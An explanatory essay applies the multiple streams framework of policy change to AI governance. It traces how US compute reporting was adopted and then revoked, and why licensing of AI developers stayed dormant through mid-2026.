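# Why some AI governance proposals are adopted while others stay dormant

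## How a proposal gets from a paper to a law

AI governance is the rules, agreements and institutions that steer how companies and governments build and use artificial intelligence. Many of the rules began as proposals from a university group, a think tank or a company for a duty that nobody yet had. Some of those duties are now law. Others have been in the literature for years, with detailed designs and some supporters, but no government has adopted them.

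In 2023, US policymakers considered both compute reporting and licensing for the same small group of very capable AI models. President Biden's executive order on AI made compute reporting a binding duty that October, which lasted until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Senators and the heads of AI companies discussed licensing in public, but no federal rule included it. The subject matter alone therefore cannot explain the difference.

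Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Compute reporting rules require companies to tell the government about large training runs or large computing clusters. These rules usually cover a model or its developer above a set number of operations, called a compute threshold. Licensing requires companies to get the government's permission before they develop or release certain models. In an outside audit, someone independent of the developer checks its models or safety procedures against a stated standard. All three measures apply mainly to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, though each law defines that group differently.

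### A ladder of outcomes

"Adopted" can mean that a company signed a pledge or that a legislature passed a statute enforced by fines, so it helps to rank proposals by how close they have come to binding law.

| Rung | What has happened | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Published | Someone has set the proposal out in a paper or brief | Dormant |
| Discussed by officials | Legislators or civil servants have taken it up in a hearing, consultation or strategy | Dormant |
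| Introduced | A legislator has put it into a bill, or an agency into a draft rule | Dormant |
| Adopted as a voluntary commitment | Companies or governments have formally promised it, with no legal penalty for breaking the promise | Adopted, voluntary |
| Enacted | A legislature, president or agency has written it into a binding rule | Adopted, binding |
| In force | The date has come from which the duty applies | Adopted, binding and in force |

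A proposal is dormant in a jurisdiction if people have published and discussed it but no rule or formal commitment there includes it. A bill that has spent two years in committee with forty co-sponsors is therefore still dormant. A duty that one state has enacted can still be dormant at the federal level.

A proposal can skip stages. An executive order can turn a proposal under discussion into a binding rule without a bill, though the next president can revoke it just as quickly. Proposals can also advance in parts, as when a legislature enacts a bill's reporting clause but drops its penalties.

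Signé (2026), in *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, calls adoption successful when a government chooses one idea over its competitors and formally makes it public policy. A pledge by companies meets that definition only loosely, since no public policy has to change, so it should be labeled "voluntary". Signé also distinguishes adoption from implementation. A law can be in force and still fall well short of the results its drafters wanted.

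### Three streams

The best-known account of how proposals advance is the multiple streams framework. John Kingdon, an American political scientist, began it in 1984 with *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, a book about how subjects reach the agenda of the US federal government. According to Zohlnhöfer and Herweg's *Alive and Kicking at 40*, Kingdon never tried to turn it into a general theory. Other scholars did that, and one of them, Nikolaos Zahariadis, named the framework.

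Kingdon took the basic structure of his theory from the garbage can model of organizations, which Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen published in 1972. In their model, problems, solutions and people mix together, and the outcome depends a good deal on which of them happen to be present at the same time. The model rejects the orderly sequence in which leaders identify a problem, staff work out the options and leaders choose the best one. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) quotes a passage that describes an organization as containing solutions that exist before anyone has a problem for them to solve, and also "decision makers looking for work".

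DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, list six features of such organizations: ambiguity, time constraints, problematic preferences, unclear technology, fluid participation and stream independence. "Problematic preferences" means that most policymakers do not know early on which policy they want, and decide as they go. "Unclear technology" means that no participant understands the whole process; it does not refer to machines. "Fluid participation" means that people join and leave the process along the way.

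Ambiguity matters most. People can reasonably interpret the same facts in several ways, and unlike uncertainty, this ambiguity cannot be reduced with more data. Cairney and Zahariadis give the example of tobacco, which policymakers have seen as a source of jobs and tax revenue, as a legal product that adults may choose to harm themselves with, and as the cause of an epidemic. Each view calls for a different policy, so it matters how a proposal is framed, meaning which problem it is said to solve and which values it is said to serve.

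The framework is built on the idea that problems, proposals and politics are three independent streams, each developing on its own timetable. *Travelling Far and Wide?* (Herweg, Zahariadis and Zohlnhöfer, 2022) treats this independence as a conceptual device, which analysts can assume even in cases where the streams plainly affect one another.

The problem stream consists of conditions that might come to count as problems, though many bad conditions never do. Policymakers notice a condition when an indicator such as the unemployment rate worsens, when they hear that an existing programme is failing, or when a sudden event such as an accident draws their attention (a "focusing event"). Even then, somebody usually has to argue that the condition is a public problem and that government should deal with it. Researchers call this person a "problem broker", and a broker may have no solution to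 offer.

In Kingdon's policy stream, proposals are developed by a community of researchers, congressional staff, officials in planning and budget offices, academics and analysts at interest groups. They circulate papers, testify at hearings, draft bills that don't pass and meet informally. Kingdon called this process softening up. During it, a proposal meets objections, loses some parts, picks up others from rival proposals and becomes familiar. The process is slow and attention to a problem is usually brief, so specialists who start drafting only when an accident happens will probably finish after attention has faded.

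Proposals that come through softening up in good shape tend to meet four tests, the criteria of survival:

- Technical feasibility: the thing would work if somebody implemented it.
- Acceptable values: it fits what the policy community thinks government should do.
- Tolerable cost: often this means a slimmed-down version of the original idea.
- Receptive decision-makers: there is a reasonable chance that elected politicians would support it.

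Cairney and Zahariadis add a separate test of whether a proposal is acceptable to at least some important part of the public. The shorter list, without this test, is more common, and it still covers public opinion through the politicians.

The politics stream consists of the current government and parliament, the parties, the interest groups and what Kingdon called the national mood, which is public opinion as politicians perceive it. Politicians can act on that perception even when it is wrong.

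### Windows and coupling

The problem, policy and political streams usually run separately. A policy window is a limited period in which advocates can get a proposal or a problem considered. Herweg and colleagues distinguish two kinds by the stream in which they open. A problem window opens when an indicator worsens substantially or when a crisis or bad feedback focuses attention on one problem, and especially when politicians think the problem could lose them the next election. A political window opens when the government changes or the national mood shifts. No window opens in the policy stream, because a new design, however good, does not by itself create an occasion to adopt it.

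A policy entrepreneur is a person or group, inside or outside government, that spends time, money or reputation to get a proposal adopted. Signé allows that policy entrepreneurs can open policy windows themselves, while in Herweg and colleagues' version they can only use windows that are already open. Herweg and colleagues' version is easier to check against a case, because an analyst can look for the window without first knowing whether the entrepreneur succeeded.

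In coupling, the policy entrepreneur joins a problem, a worked-out proposal and political support while a window is open. Kingdon, quoted by Cairney and Zahariadis, describes advocates who "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand". After an accident, the problem is already recognised, and the entrepreneur has to show that the proposal answers it. After an election, there may be no particular problem, only a new government with a programme, and the entrepreneur has to show that the proposal belongs in that programme and find a problem for the proposal to solve.

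The streams also have to be ready. In Herweg and colleagues' account, this means that policymakers see a problem that deserves attention, a viable proposal exists, and at least one political entrepreneur actively backs it. A political entrepreneur is a political leader, such as a minister or an influential member of parliament, who is willing to seek a majority for the proposal. They need not have helped design it, and often a policy entrepreneur has persuaded them to support it.

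Herweg, Zahariadis and Zohlnhöfer (2023), cited in Zohlnhöfer and Herweg, combine these ideas into the framework's core hypothesis: an agenda change is more likely when a window is open, all three streams are ready, and a policy entrepreneur is pushing for the change. Because the hypothesis is about likelihood, a single proposal that fails with all three conditions in place does not refute it. The hypothesis also covers only agenda change, which is well short of a law. A proposal that has got this far may have reached only "introduced" on the ladder.

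### The second coupling

Kingdon's book covered only agenda-setting. In 2015 Herweg, Christian Huß and Zohlnhöfer extended the framework to decision-making by adding a second coupling. If the first coupling succeeds, a decision window opens and a political entrepreneur takes over from the policy entrepreneur. The political entrepreneur must then assemble a majority in whichever body makes the decision. Formal institutions matter much more at this stage because a committee chair, a second chamber or a president may be able to block the proposal. Political scientists call any person or body with that power a veto actor.

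The political entrepreneur has three instruments for winning over veto actors or getting around them. Concessions change the proposal, for example by raising a threshold, delaying the start date or adding an exemption. Package deals leave the proposal as it is but tie it to something else that the reluctant side wants. Manipulation influences how others see the choice, for instance by framing the proposal so that it appeals to a value they hold or avoids one they would defend. Zohlnhöfer and Herweg note that laws made this way are ambiguous, so the people who implement them keep arguing over what they mean.

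Researchers disagree about how finished a proposal is when it reaches this stage. In the 2015 model, the first coupling produces a worked-out proposal. Signé reports a revision by Øvald (2024) in which it produces only a policy commitment, a promise to do something about the problem, and later bargaining determines much of the content. If Øvald is right, advocates still need to be involved after the minister has promised to act.

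A shortcut in the US legislative system is to attach a proposal to a bill already in progress. Cairney and Zahariadis point out that many people try this with their favourite solutions when a major bill looks likely to pass. The proposal then relies on a majority that others built for different reasons. Signé also describes "venue shopping", in which advocates move a proposal to another forum, such as from the federal level to the states, to seek a more sympathetic audience.

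### Parliaments, the European Union and autocracies

The framework fits Washington best, and scholars have had to adjust it for other places. In parliamentary systems, parties matter more than interest groups or the national mood, and the parties' own experts belong to the policy community. Zohlnhöfer and Herweg think the basic structure holds for the European Union, but they see a problem with the politics stream because it is unclear whether to look for one European mood or many national ones.

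The multiple streams framework needs more adjustment for autocracies, among which Herweg and colleagues count China. In an autocracy, a proposal's survival depends mainly on whether the leader is expected to approve it, and cost and feasibility may matter less when the leadership cares a great deal about a project. Problem brokers, who persuade policymakers to treat an issue as a problem, tend to come from the bureaucracy or the leader's own circle, particularly where the state controls the press. The leadership may also choose a proposal first, after which its author becomes its advocate, which the literature calls commissioning.

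In a democracy, specialists can keep circulating a proposal that the government opposes, because an election may bring in a more receptive one. Changes of leadership are rare in an autocracy, so specialists there have little reason to keep circulating a proposal that the present leaders would reject.

### An invented example

Suppose a state has 2,000 footbridges that belong to hotels, shopping centres and private estates but are open to the public. No office keeps a list of them. An engineer at the state university publishes a paper proposing that every owner commission a yearly load test and send the result to the transport department. Her proposal is at the first stage, and for a while only other engineers read it.

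She presents it to the department, where officials reply that they have two inspectors and could not process 2,000 test results. The hotel association objects to the price of load tests. A legislative aide warns her that members dislike anything that looks like the state running private property. Over three years she rewrites it. The new version covers the 400 bridges longer than 30 metres and replaces the load test with a visual inspection by an engineer the owner chooses. The two inspectors can handle 400 short reports, owners can afford the inspections, the property stays in private hands, and the chair of the transport committee has said he could accept the proposal. It now meets all four criteria for survival but is still dormant.

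Then a hotel footbridge collapses and injures eleven people. A local reporter finds out that nobody in government knows how many such bridges exist, and writes about it for a week. The collapse is the focusing event, and the reporter is the problem broker, because her articles present the collapse as a sign of what the state doesn't know rather than as one hotel's bad luck. The governor faces re-election in the spring, and his opponent has begun to mention bridges. A problem window is open. The engineer, who has already worked on her proposal in the evenings for three years and lost some professional standing over it, drives to the capital with two pages of draft text and explains that a yearly inspection would have found the corroded hanger.

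If the bridge had held, she might have waited for a political window instead. A new governor elected on a promise to revive tourism would not have cared about the corroded hangers themselves, so she would have had to pitch the same two pages as a way to reassure visitors.

The committee chair takes the text and becomes its political entrepreneur. His committee is already considering a road-maintenance bill, so he adds the footbridge duty as an amendment, which completes the first coupling. He needs 21 votes in the single 40-member chamber and counts 16. He raises the length limit to 50 metres, a concession that wins over three members with many hotels in their districts. Two rural members are indifferent to footbridges but want money for culverts, so he adds it to the same bill, and this package deal gets him to 21. The finance committee could still claim jurisdiction over the amendment as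 a new inspection programme and delay it. He presents it as a change to record-keeping, which is true but incomplete, and the finance committee lets it pass.

The governor enacts the duty by signing the bill in May, and it comes into force the following January. If the chair had stopped at 20 votes, the proposal would have stayed at the "introduced" stage, as dormant as before the collapse. The duty applies to 150 of the 2,000 bridges. It would not have applied to the hotel bridge that fell, because that bridge measured 41 metres.

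## How compute reporting was prepared and adopted

Compute reporting became a binding duty for American companies a little over two years after a research paper suggested it. Companies answered one compulsory survey before President Trump revoked the order that the duty was based on. The duty has ended, but its reporting threshold, 10^26 operations, now helps define who is covered by laws with quite different requirements.

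### From watching companies to asking them

In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) proposed that governments build a permanent capacity to measure AI. Jess Whittlestone was then at the University of Cambridge and Jack Clark at the AI company Anthropic. They thought advances such as facial recognition and deepfakes kept catching governments off guard partly because officials consulted experts only occasionally. Most of the pilot projects they suggested had little to do with compute. They wanted officials to look for gaps in datasets, run competitions in robotics and computer vision, and compare countries by their research publications.

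Whittlestone and Clark treated compute mainly as an early warning. They wrote that the computing power used to develop a language model is directly related to how much good or harm the model might do. A government that monitored where developers were using large amounts of compute could therefore learn early who was about to have a very capable system.

The 2021 paper supplied the reason for compute reporting but did not propose that companies report anything. In a footnote, it ruled out access to company information beyond what an ordinary customer could expect. Its method for estimating compute was to read research papers, which works only as long as developers publish enough detail.

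A government that asks a developer how much compute it used also needs a way to check the answer. Yonadav Shavit's 2023 work on verifying training runs addressed this problem.

In July 2023, a much larger group of 24 authors, including Whittlestone and Shavit, published *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023). They came from universities, think tanks, a law firm and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper called for safety standards, ways to make developers comply, and "regulatory visibility", meaning that regulators know what developers are doing. It listed mandatory reporting as one way to achieve visibility, along with voluntary disclosure, audits and whistleblower protection. It listed licensing as one way to secure compliance.

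Their appendix discussed which models a rule should cover. It gave 10^26 operations only as an example of one option, and the authors wrote that they had no definite recommendation. They liked that a compute threshold is simple and objective, that a developer can work out in advance whether a planned model will cross it, and that anyone who can pay for that much compute can probably also pay for compliance. They estimated that the compute for a run of 10^26 operations would cost close to $100 million or more. They also recognized that the threshold would become outdated as algorithms improved, and suggested a formula that would lower it over time, much as US law adjusts some sums of money for inflation.

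### Who carried it into the White House

President Biden signed his executive order on 30 October 2023, less than four months later. The idea was therefore available to his staff, but the dates are not evidence that any of them took it from these papers.

The wording is better evidence that the order drew on the July paper. The reporting duty in *Executive Order 14110* (2023) applies to "dual-use foundation models", defined to include models "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". The matching item in the July paper is "Evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation". Both texts also list helping non-experts make weapons and enabling powerful cyberattacks, and both contain the number 10^26. The order's definition leaves out the July paper's remaining example, personalised disinformation. Two groups of drafters are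 unlikely to have chosen such similar phrases independently, though both could have drawn on a third document.

They may also have had a colleague in common. Tantum Collins co-authored the July paper. According to his publisher's biography, Penguin Random House's *Tantum Collins*, he handled AI issues at the National Security Council under Biden and had earlier worked at the White House science office. The biography gives no dates for either job and does not mention the order, so it shows a personal connection but not who drafted what.

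The leadership of the RAND Corporation, a large American think tank, had admitted helping the White House with the order days before Biden signed it, according to a letter to RAND on the Senate Commerce Committee's website. The letter also cites a Politico report that RAND staff supplied "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4, which contains the reporting duty. According to the letter, the order includes all six recommendations that a senior RAND official had made in testimony to Congress.

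The letter comes from a critic of RAND, who accuses the organization of close ties to technology companies that gain from the order and complains that a RAND spokesperson later played down its contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) adds little independent support because it retells the same Politico story. Still, RAND and its critic seem to agree that RAND contributed to the text, though they disagree about how much. That makes RAND the best-documented policy entrepreneur in this case.

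Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, had asked for more than reporting. Anderljung and colleagues quote him as saying "I think we need a licensing regime". The order required developers of large models to submit reports but not to obtain licences.

Critics have drawn wider conclusions from the careers of the people involved. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* traces links between two Biden officials, Buchanan and Matheny, and the think tank CSET, but concedes that such links do not mean the think tank or its donors dictated anyone's opinions. The same caveat applies to Collins. The evidence for the 2021 paper's influence is weaker still, consisting only of the order of events and the fact that one of its two authors later co-wrote the 2023 paper.

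### What the order required

The order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from companies that were developing dual-use foundation models or had shown an intent to do so. These companies would have to keep the government informed about their training plans and how they protected training from sophisticated attackers. They would also have to report who owned and held the model's weights (the numbers that determine its outputs), how they protected those weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. Until the federal standards agency NIST had written guidance for red-teaming, companies would have to include any results on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication.

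Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster also had to report its existence, location and computing power.

Biden relied on the Defense Production Act for both duties. This 1950 law lets the president ensure that American industry can supply the national defense, which the act defines to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. Under the act, the president may demand reports and records from any person, including for studies of American industry's capabilities. Biden therefore needed no new law, and an earlier executive order had delegated that power to the Commerce Department.

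The choice of statute affected how officials justified the reporting duty. Anderljung and colleagues had argued mainly from public safety. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency given the job, instead cited aircraft, missiles and signals intelligence in its draft rule, published in the Federal Register as *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). BIS reasoned that defence suppliers would build AI models into their products, so the government needed to know which models were coming, how reliable they were and how well their makers protected them.

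### Counting to 10^26

The order set provisional reporting thresholds, which Commerce was to replace and then update regularly. They covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. They also covered any computing cluster that was in one data centre, had fast enough internal connections and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second.

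A developer can estimate its own total from two numbers. A language model learns from text cut into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and its parameters are the adjustable numbers that training sets. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition when the model makes a prediction, which makes two operations. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about four more. Hence the usual approximation:

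training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with 10^12 parameters (a trillion) and 1.7 × 10^13 training tokens (17 trillion) comes to

6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 = 1.02 × 10^26

and its developer has to report. With 16 trillion tokens the total is 9.6 × 10^25 and the developer does not. Counting conventions matter at this margin. BIS specified in its draft rule that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. If a company could count the pair as one, the first model would come out at 5.1 × 10^25, far below the line.

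A biological model with 20 billion parameters would cross 10^23 operations after training on about 840 billion tokens. The cluster threshold fits the general one fairly well. A cluster running at 10^20 operations per second would need a million seconds, or about 12 days, to reach 10^26 operations. Training runs achieve less than their chips' theoretical maximum, and at 40 percent of it the same run would take 29 days. The hardware reporting duty therefore covered facilities that could complete a reportable run in about a month.

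### How it scored on the criteria of survival

By October 2023 compute reporting did well on the four tests that Kingdon thought a proposal must meet before it is ready.

| Criterion | Position in October 2023 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Technical feasibility | A developer can calculate the figure before training starts, but outsiders cannot easily check it | Pass, with a gap |
| Acceptable values | The government receives information, and the company still decides what to train and release | Pass |
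| Tolerable cost | Only companies able to spend around $100 million on one training run cross the general line | Clear pass |
| Receptive decision-makers | The president wanted an order on AI and already had the legal power | Pass, while he held office |

The first and third scores are based on points that Anderljung and colleagues had already made in July, so they don't rely on hindsight. The last score is nearly circular, because the best evidence that the White House was receptive is that it adopted the proposal.

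Later estimates by BIS support the score on cost. BIS expected between zero and 15 companies to exceed the thresholds for models and clusters, all of them well-resourced technology firms, and estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year. Spread over 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or two months of one employee's time. Nobody had to stop or delay a training run, and universities and small firms faced almost no burden.

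### One survey and a draft rule

On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified. In practice, the reporting duty consisted of this survey. Regular reporting required a regulation, which BIS proposed on 11 September 2024.

Under the draft, a company would email BIS every quarter if it had started a training run above 10^26 operations, or planned one within six months. BIS would send back detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company with nothing further to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop reporting. BIS kept the threshold for models and left biological models to a separate survey. It made larger changes to the definition of a cluster, raising the required connection speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and dropping the condition that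 all the machines be in one data centre. Under that condition, a company could have avoided the duty to report by spreading its machines over two buildings.

It is uncertain whether any model crossed 10^26 while the order was in force. BIS wrote in September 2024 that the threshold "currently exceeds all or virtually all models in use", citing an April 2024 survey of large models by the research group Epoch AI. The statement is good evidence for the order's first six months, weaker evidence for the following summer, and no evidence for the last four months before the revocation. "Virtually all" also allows for exceptions. The companies' own answers might settle the question, but the Defense Production Act keeps them confidential. A company could also owe a report without having finished such a model, because the duty extended to planned training runs.

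Setting the threshold above nearly every model on the market probably made adoption easier, because companies were accepting a duty that would apply mostly to models they had not yet built.

BIS took comments until 11 October 2024 and had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The quarterly duty therefore stayed on the "introduced" rung of the ladder. The order itself had been binding, but Biden had used a legal route that didn't require a vote in Congress, so the duty could be ended without one.

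### The threshold without the duty

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, calls the order the "first living example of a compute threshold". Others soon followed. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25, and state laws on frontier AI adopted 10^26 to help define whom they cover. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that US rules on outbound investment also use training compute.

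Compute thresholds have also spread through proposals for international agreements, all of them dormant. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight such proposals, four of which name a figure. All four measure compute in operations, but the level above which training would be forbidden ranges from 10^24 to 10^27, a thousandfold difference. Three of the four add a lower level at which licensing or monitoring would begin, ranging from 10^22 to 10^25.

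The federal reporting duty has not been similarly revived. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 deals with advanced AI and cybersecurity. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, it asks companies to voluntarily give the government access to certain frontier models for a cybersecurity review, up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The 2023 duty, by contrast, was compulsory and covered training runs that companies were still planning, as well as the clusters they would use. In August 2026, *The Closing Window* still recommended that governments introduce mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles.

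A compute threshold is much easier to reuse than a reporting duty. Anyone drafting a bill on frontier AI has to define "frontier", and the threshold of 10^26 operations already has an official precedent and a method of calculation. Drafters can use it whatever they decide to require of the covered companies. A reporting duty needs an agency that can receive and read the reports, and a government that wants them. The fact that later laws use the threshold is therefore weak evidence that the original proposal succeeded.

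### Is training compute worth counting?

Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, objected to compute thresholds on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. The most common objection is that training compute is a poor proxy for what a model can do. Researchers can predict a model's average error from its training compute quite well, but particular abilities may appear abruptly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* gives the example of OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Early versions scored close to zero on arithmetic until performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 training operations.

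The objection has become stronger as developers have put more compute into inference, the work a model does when it answers a request. A model that reasons at length, or produces many attempts and picks the best, can do better without more training. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a capability that would take 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in a single pass may take only 10^24 in one that uses more compute at inference. This hundredfold saving is a possibility, not a measured average, but a much smaller saving would be enough to take a model below the threshold. None of the threshold regimes that *Beyond Training* compares imposes duties related to inference.

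The same work draws on research by Pistillo and Villalobos, who identified ways to reach frontier capabilities while staying under a threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse parts of other models, expand a model it already has, or use an unusually large amount of compute for inference. Regulators can address much of this by counting all the compute used to build a model, although no count of training compute would capture heavy use of inference. The EU counts cumulative training compute, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, and BIS included fine-tuning in its draft definition of training.

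*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* contains a possible repair, a weighted sum of the logarithms of both kinds of compute:

score = a × log(training compute) + b × log(inference compute)

If the weights a and b are equal, a model trained with a tenth of the compute of another gets the same score if it uses ten times as much at inference. The paper presents this score as an imperfect approximation. As a legal test, it would also lose one of the main advantages of the original, because a developer knows the size of its training run in advance but not how much compute customers will later use for each answer.

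Most defenders of compute thresholds acknowledge that compute is a crude measure. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* recommends it as a first filter that triggers closer scrutiny, followed by tests of the model's capabilities. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes useful thresholds as "pragmatic compromises" between what regulators care about and what they can measure. Any legal threshold, including a speed limit, sets a single cutoff on a continuous range of risk.

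This is a good defence of a reporting threshold, because a developer whose harmless model is caught loses only a few hundred hours. The defence is weaker when the same threshold triggers expensive safety requirements, because each mistake then has greater consequences and developers have more reason to design models that fall below it.

A fixed threshold also covers more companies over time, including some well behind the leaders. Training compute for frontier systems has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). At that rate it grows 64-fold in three years, so a company whose largest run used 1.6 × 10^24 operations in October 2023 would reach the 10^26 threshold in October 2026 just by keeping pace.

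Meanwhile, better algorithms let developers do more with the same compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* cites estimates that these improvements have the same effect as doubling the compute budget every nine months. Over the same three years, that is a factor of 16, so a run of about 6 × 10^24 operations in October 2026 would match a run of 10^26 in October 2023. The threshold should fall if the danger comes from a fixed level of capability, but rise if regulators want to cover only the few leading developers.

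Biden's order told Commerce to keep the technical conditions for reporting up to date. In 2024, BIS revised the cluster definition but left the threshold at 10^26 operations. The order's revocation ended both the reporting duty and the updates. Nobody adopted the formula Anderljung and colleagues had suggested for lowering the threshold over time.

The gap in the feasibility score also remains. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares the United States, the EU and the UK and finds that all three have relied on developers' own figures. None has an independent technical way to check that reported figures are accurate or that a company has disclosed all the training runs it should. Governments adopted the threshold without the verification that Shavit was working on in 2023, which remains dormant.

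## Why licensing of AI developers stayed dormant in the United States

Licensing had a better start in Washington than compute reporting. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the Senate for licensing in May 2023, more than five months before President Biden ordered companies to report their training runs. But by the summer of 2026 no licensing bill had left committee. The government came closest to licensing in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used an export law to require a licence for two models from one company, then dropped the requirement within three weeks.

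A company can carry on with its plans once it has sent in a report, but if it needs a licence, it has to wait for an answer. A licensing agency therefore needs three things that a reporting agency can do without: grounds for refusing, enough staff to decide in reasonable time, and the legal power to stop a company that goes ahead without a licence.

### From Altman's testimony to a Senate framework

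At a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on 16 May 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed a new agency to license any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities. The agency would be able to withdraw the licence of a company that broke its safety standards. Altman also wanted outside audits and tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model could copy itself, but he did not want the rules to burden small start-ups. IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, saw no need for a new agency and preferred to build on existing regulators.

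The leaders of the subcommittee, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, took up the idea in a framework published by Blumenthal's office in September 2023. It would have required companies to register with an independent oversight body if they developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To get a licence, a developer would have needed programmes for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and incident reporting. The body could have audited applicants, and strict conflict-of-interest rules would have limited its staff's ties to the industry.

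The framework was wider than Altman's proposal because it covered facial recognition systems, which can be small and cheap to train. The senators required developers to have a testing programme but left out the hardest part, which was to define what test result would justify refusing a licence.

In April 2024 Mitt Romney and three other senators published a narrower framework covering only biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear risks. It proposed tiers of licence that would let developers release low-risk models openly but offer riskier ones only to vetted customers. The senators left open whether an existing department, a coordinating body or a new agency should issue the licences. Neither framework was a bill, so licensing stayed on the "discussed by officials" rung.

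By May 2025, Altman had changed his position, telling the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before companies released powerful AI would be "disastrous" for American leadership. Licensing had lost its most prominent corporate supporter, but it had already been dormant during the two years he supported it.

### Compulsory testing without a pass mark

Hawley and Blumenthal tried again on 29 September 2025 with the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025). The bill would cover any system trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold from Biden's revoked executive order. Developers would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Nobody could deploy a covered system without complying. The fine would be at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit.

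The bill before Congress would require AI developers to take part in testing by the Department of Energy and supply what the department asks for. The department would test for such things as loss of human control and deception by the model, then give the developer a formal report. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes this as placing "pre-market approvals" inside an energy agency, but nothing in the bill lets the department reject a model because of what the report contains. A developer could lawfully release a model the day after receiving an alarming report. The department's leverage would come from asking for more material or finding that a developer had not fully participated.

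Under the bill, licensing would only be considered later. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary of Energy would have to send Congress a plan recommending standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements based on the test results. This was a reasonable way to address the gap in the 2023 framework, since evidence would be collected before anyone decided what a model must pass. Daniel Ho of Stanford University argued, according to Biometric Update, that testing before deployment is not enough and that governments also need reports of what goes wrong afterwards.

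The distinction between testing and licensing did not reassure opponents. The blog Chemical Facility Security News, in its *Review* (2025), conceded that the bill gave the department no regulatory oversight of developers. But it called the combination of compulsory disclosure and penalties "a de facto regulatory scheme" that was certain to become an active one, and noted that the bill provided no new money.

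In June 2026, LegisLetter's tracking page *S. 2938* still listed the bill's latest action as its referral to committee on the day it was introduced. The same idea appears in a much longer draft from the Office of Senator Blackburn, which also covers children's online safety and AI companions. One title of that draft has the same three section headings as the Hawley–Blumenthal programme.

### The drug-approval comparison

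In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave access only to selected partners. The administration had resisted AI regulation, but its officials now faced a problem they considered urgent.

On 6 May Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, described a possible executive order under which companies would release such models only once they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a new medicine in the United States, so Hassett's description, taken literally, was of full licensing. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day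 government access to frontier models* reported that one early draft of the order would have made vetting mandatory.

That version did not last. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, reportedly played down Hassett's remarks inside the administration (Görgen, 2026, *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*). The later draft printed in Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* was voluntary throughout. Developers could give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 90 days before its planned release to other trusted partners. The National Security Agency (NSA) would make the final decision on which models were covered, using a classified benchmark. One clause stated that nothing in the section authorized mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting.

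President Trump was due to sign this draft on 21 May but called off the ceremony hours beforehand. He told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Görgen, relying on the *Washington Post*, reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had each spoken to Trump since the previous evening. Sacks reportedly feared that a voluntary review could become a de facto licensing regime (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026, *AI Governance by Phone Call*). Gizmodo, also citing press reports, says that too few chief executives could attend. Both explanations may be true.

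He signed the order twelve days later. The signed text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), keeps the licensing clause word for word. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's comparison of the two versions, finds two notable differences in the section on frontier models. The period of government access fell from 90 days to 30, though some people in the industry had wanted 14, and the Secretary of Commerce joined the list of officials to consult.

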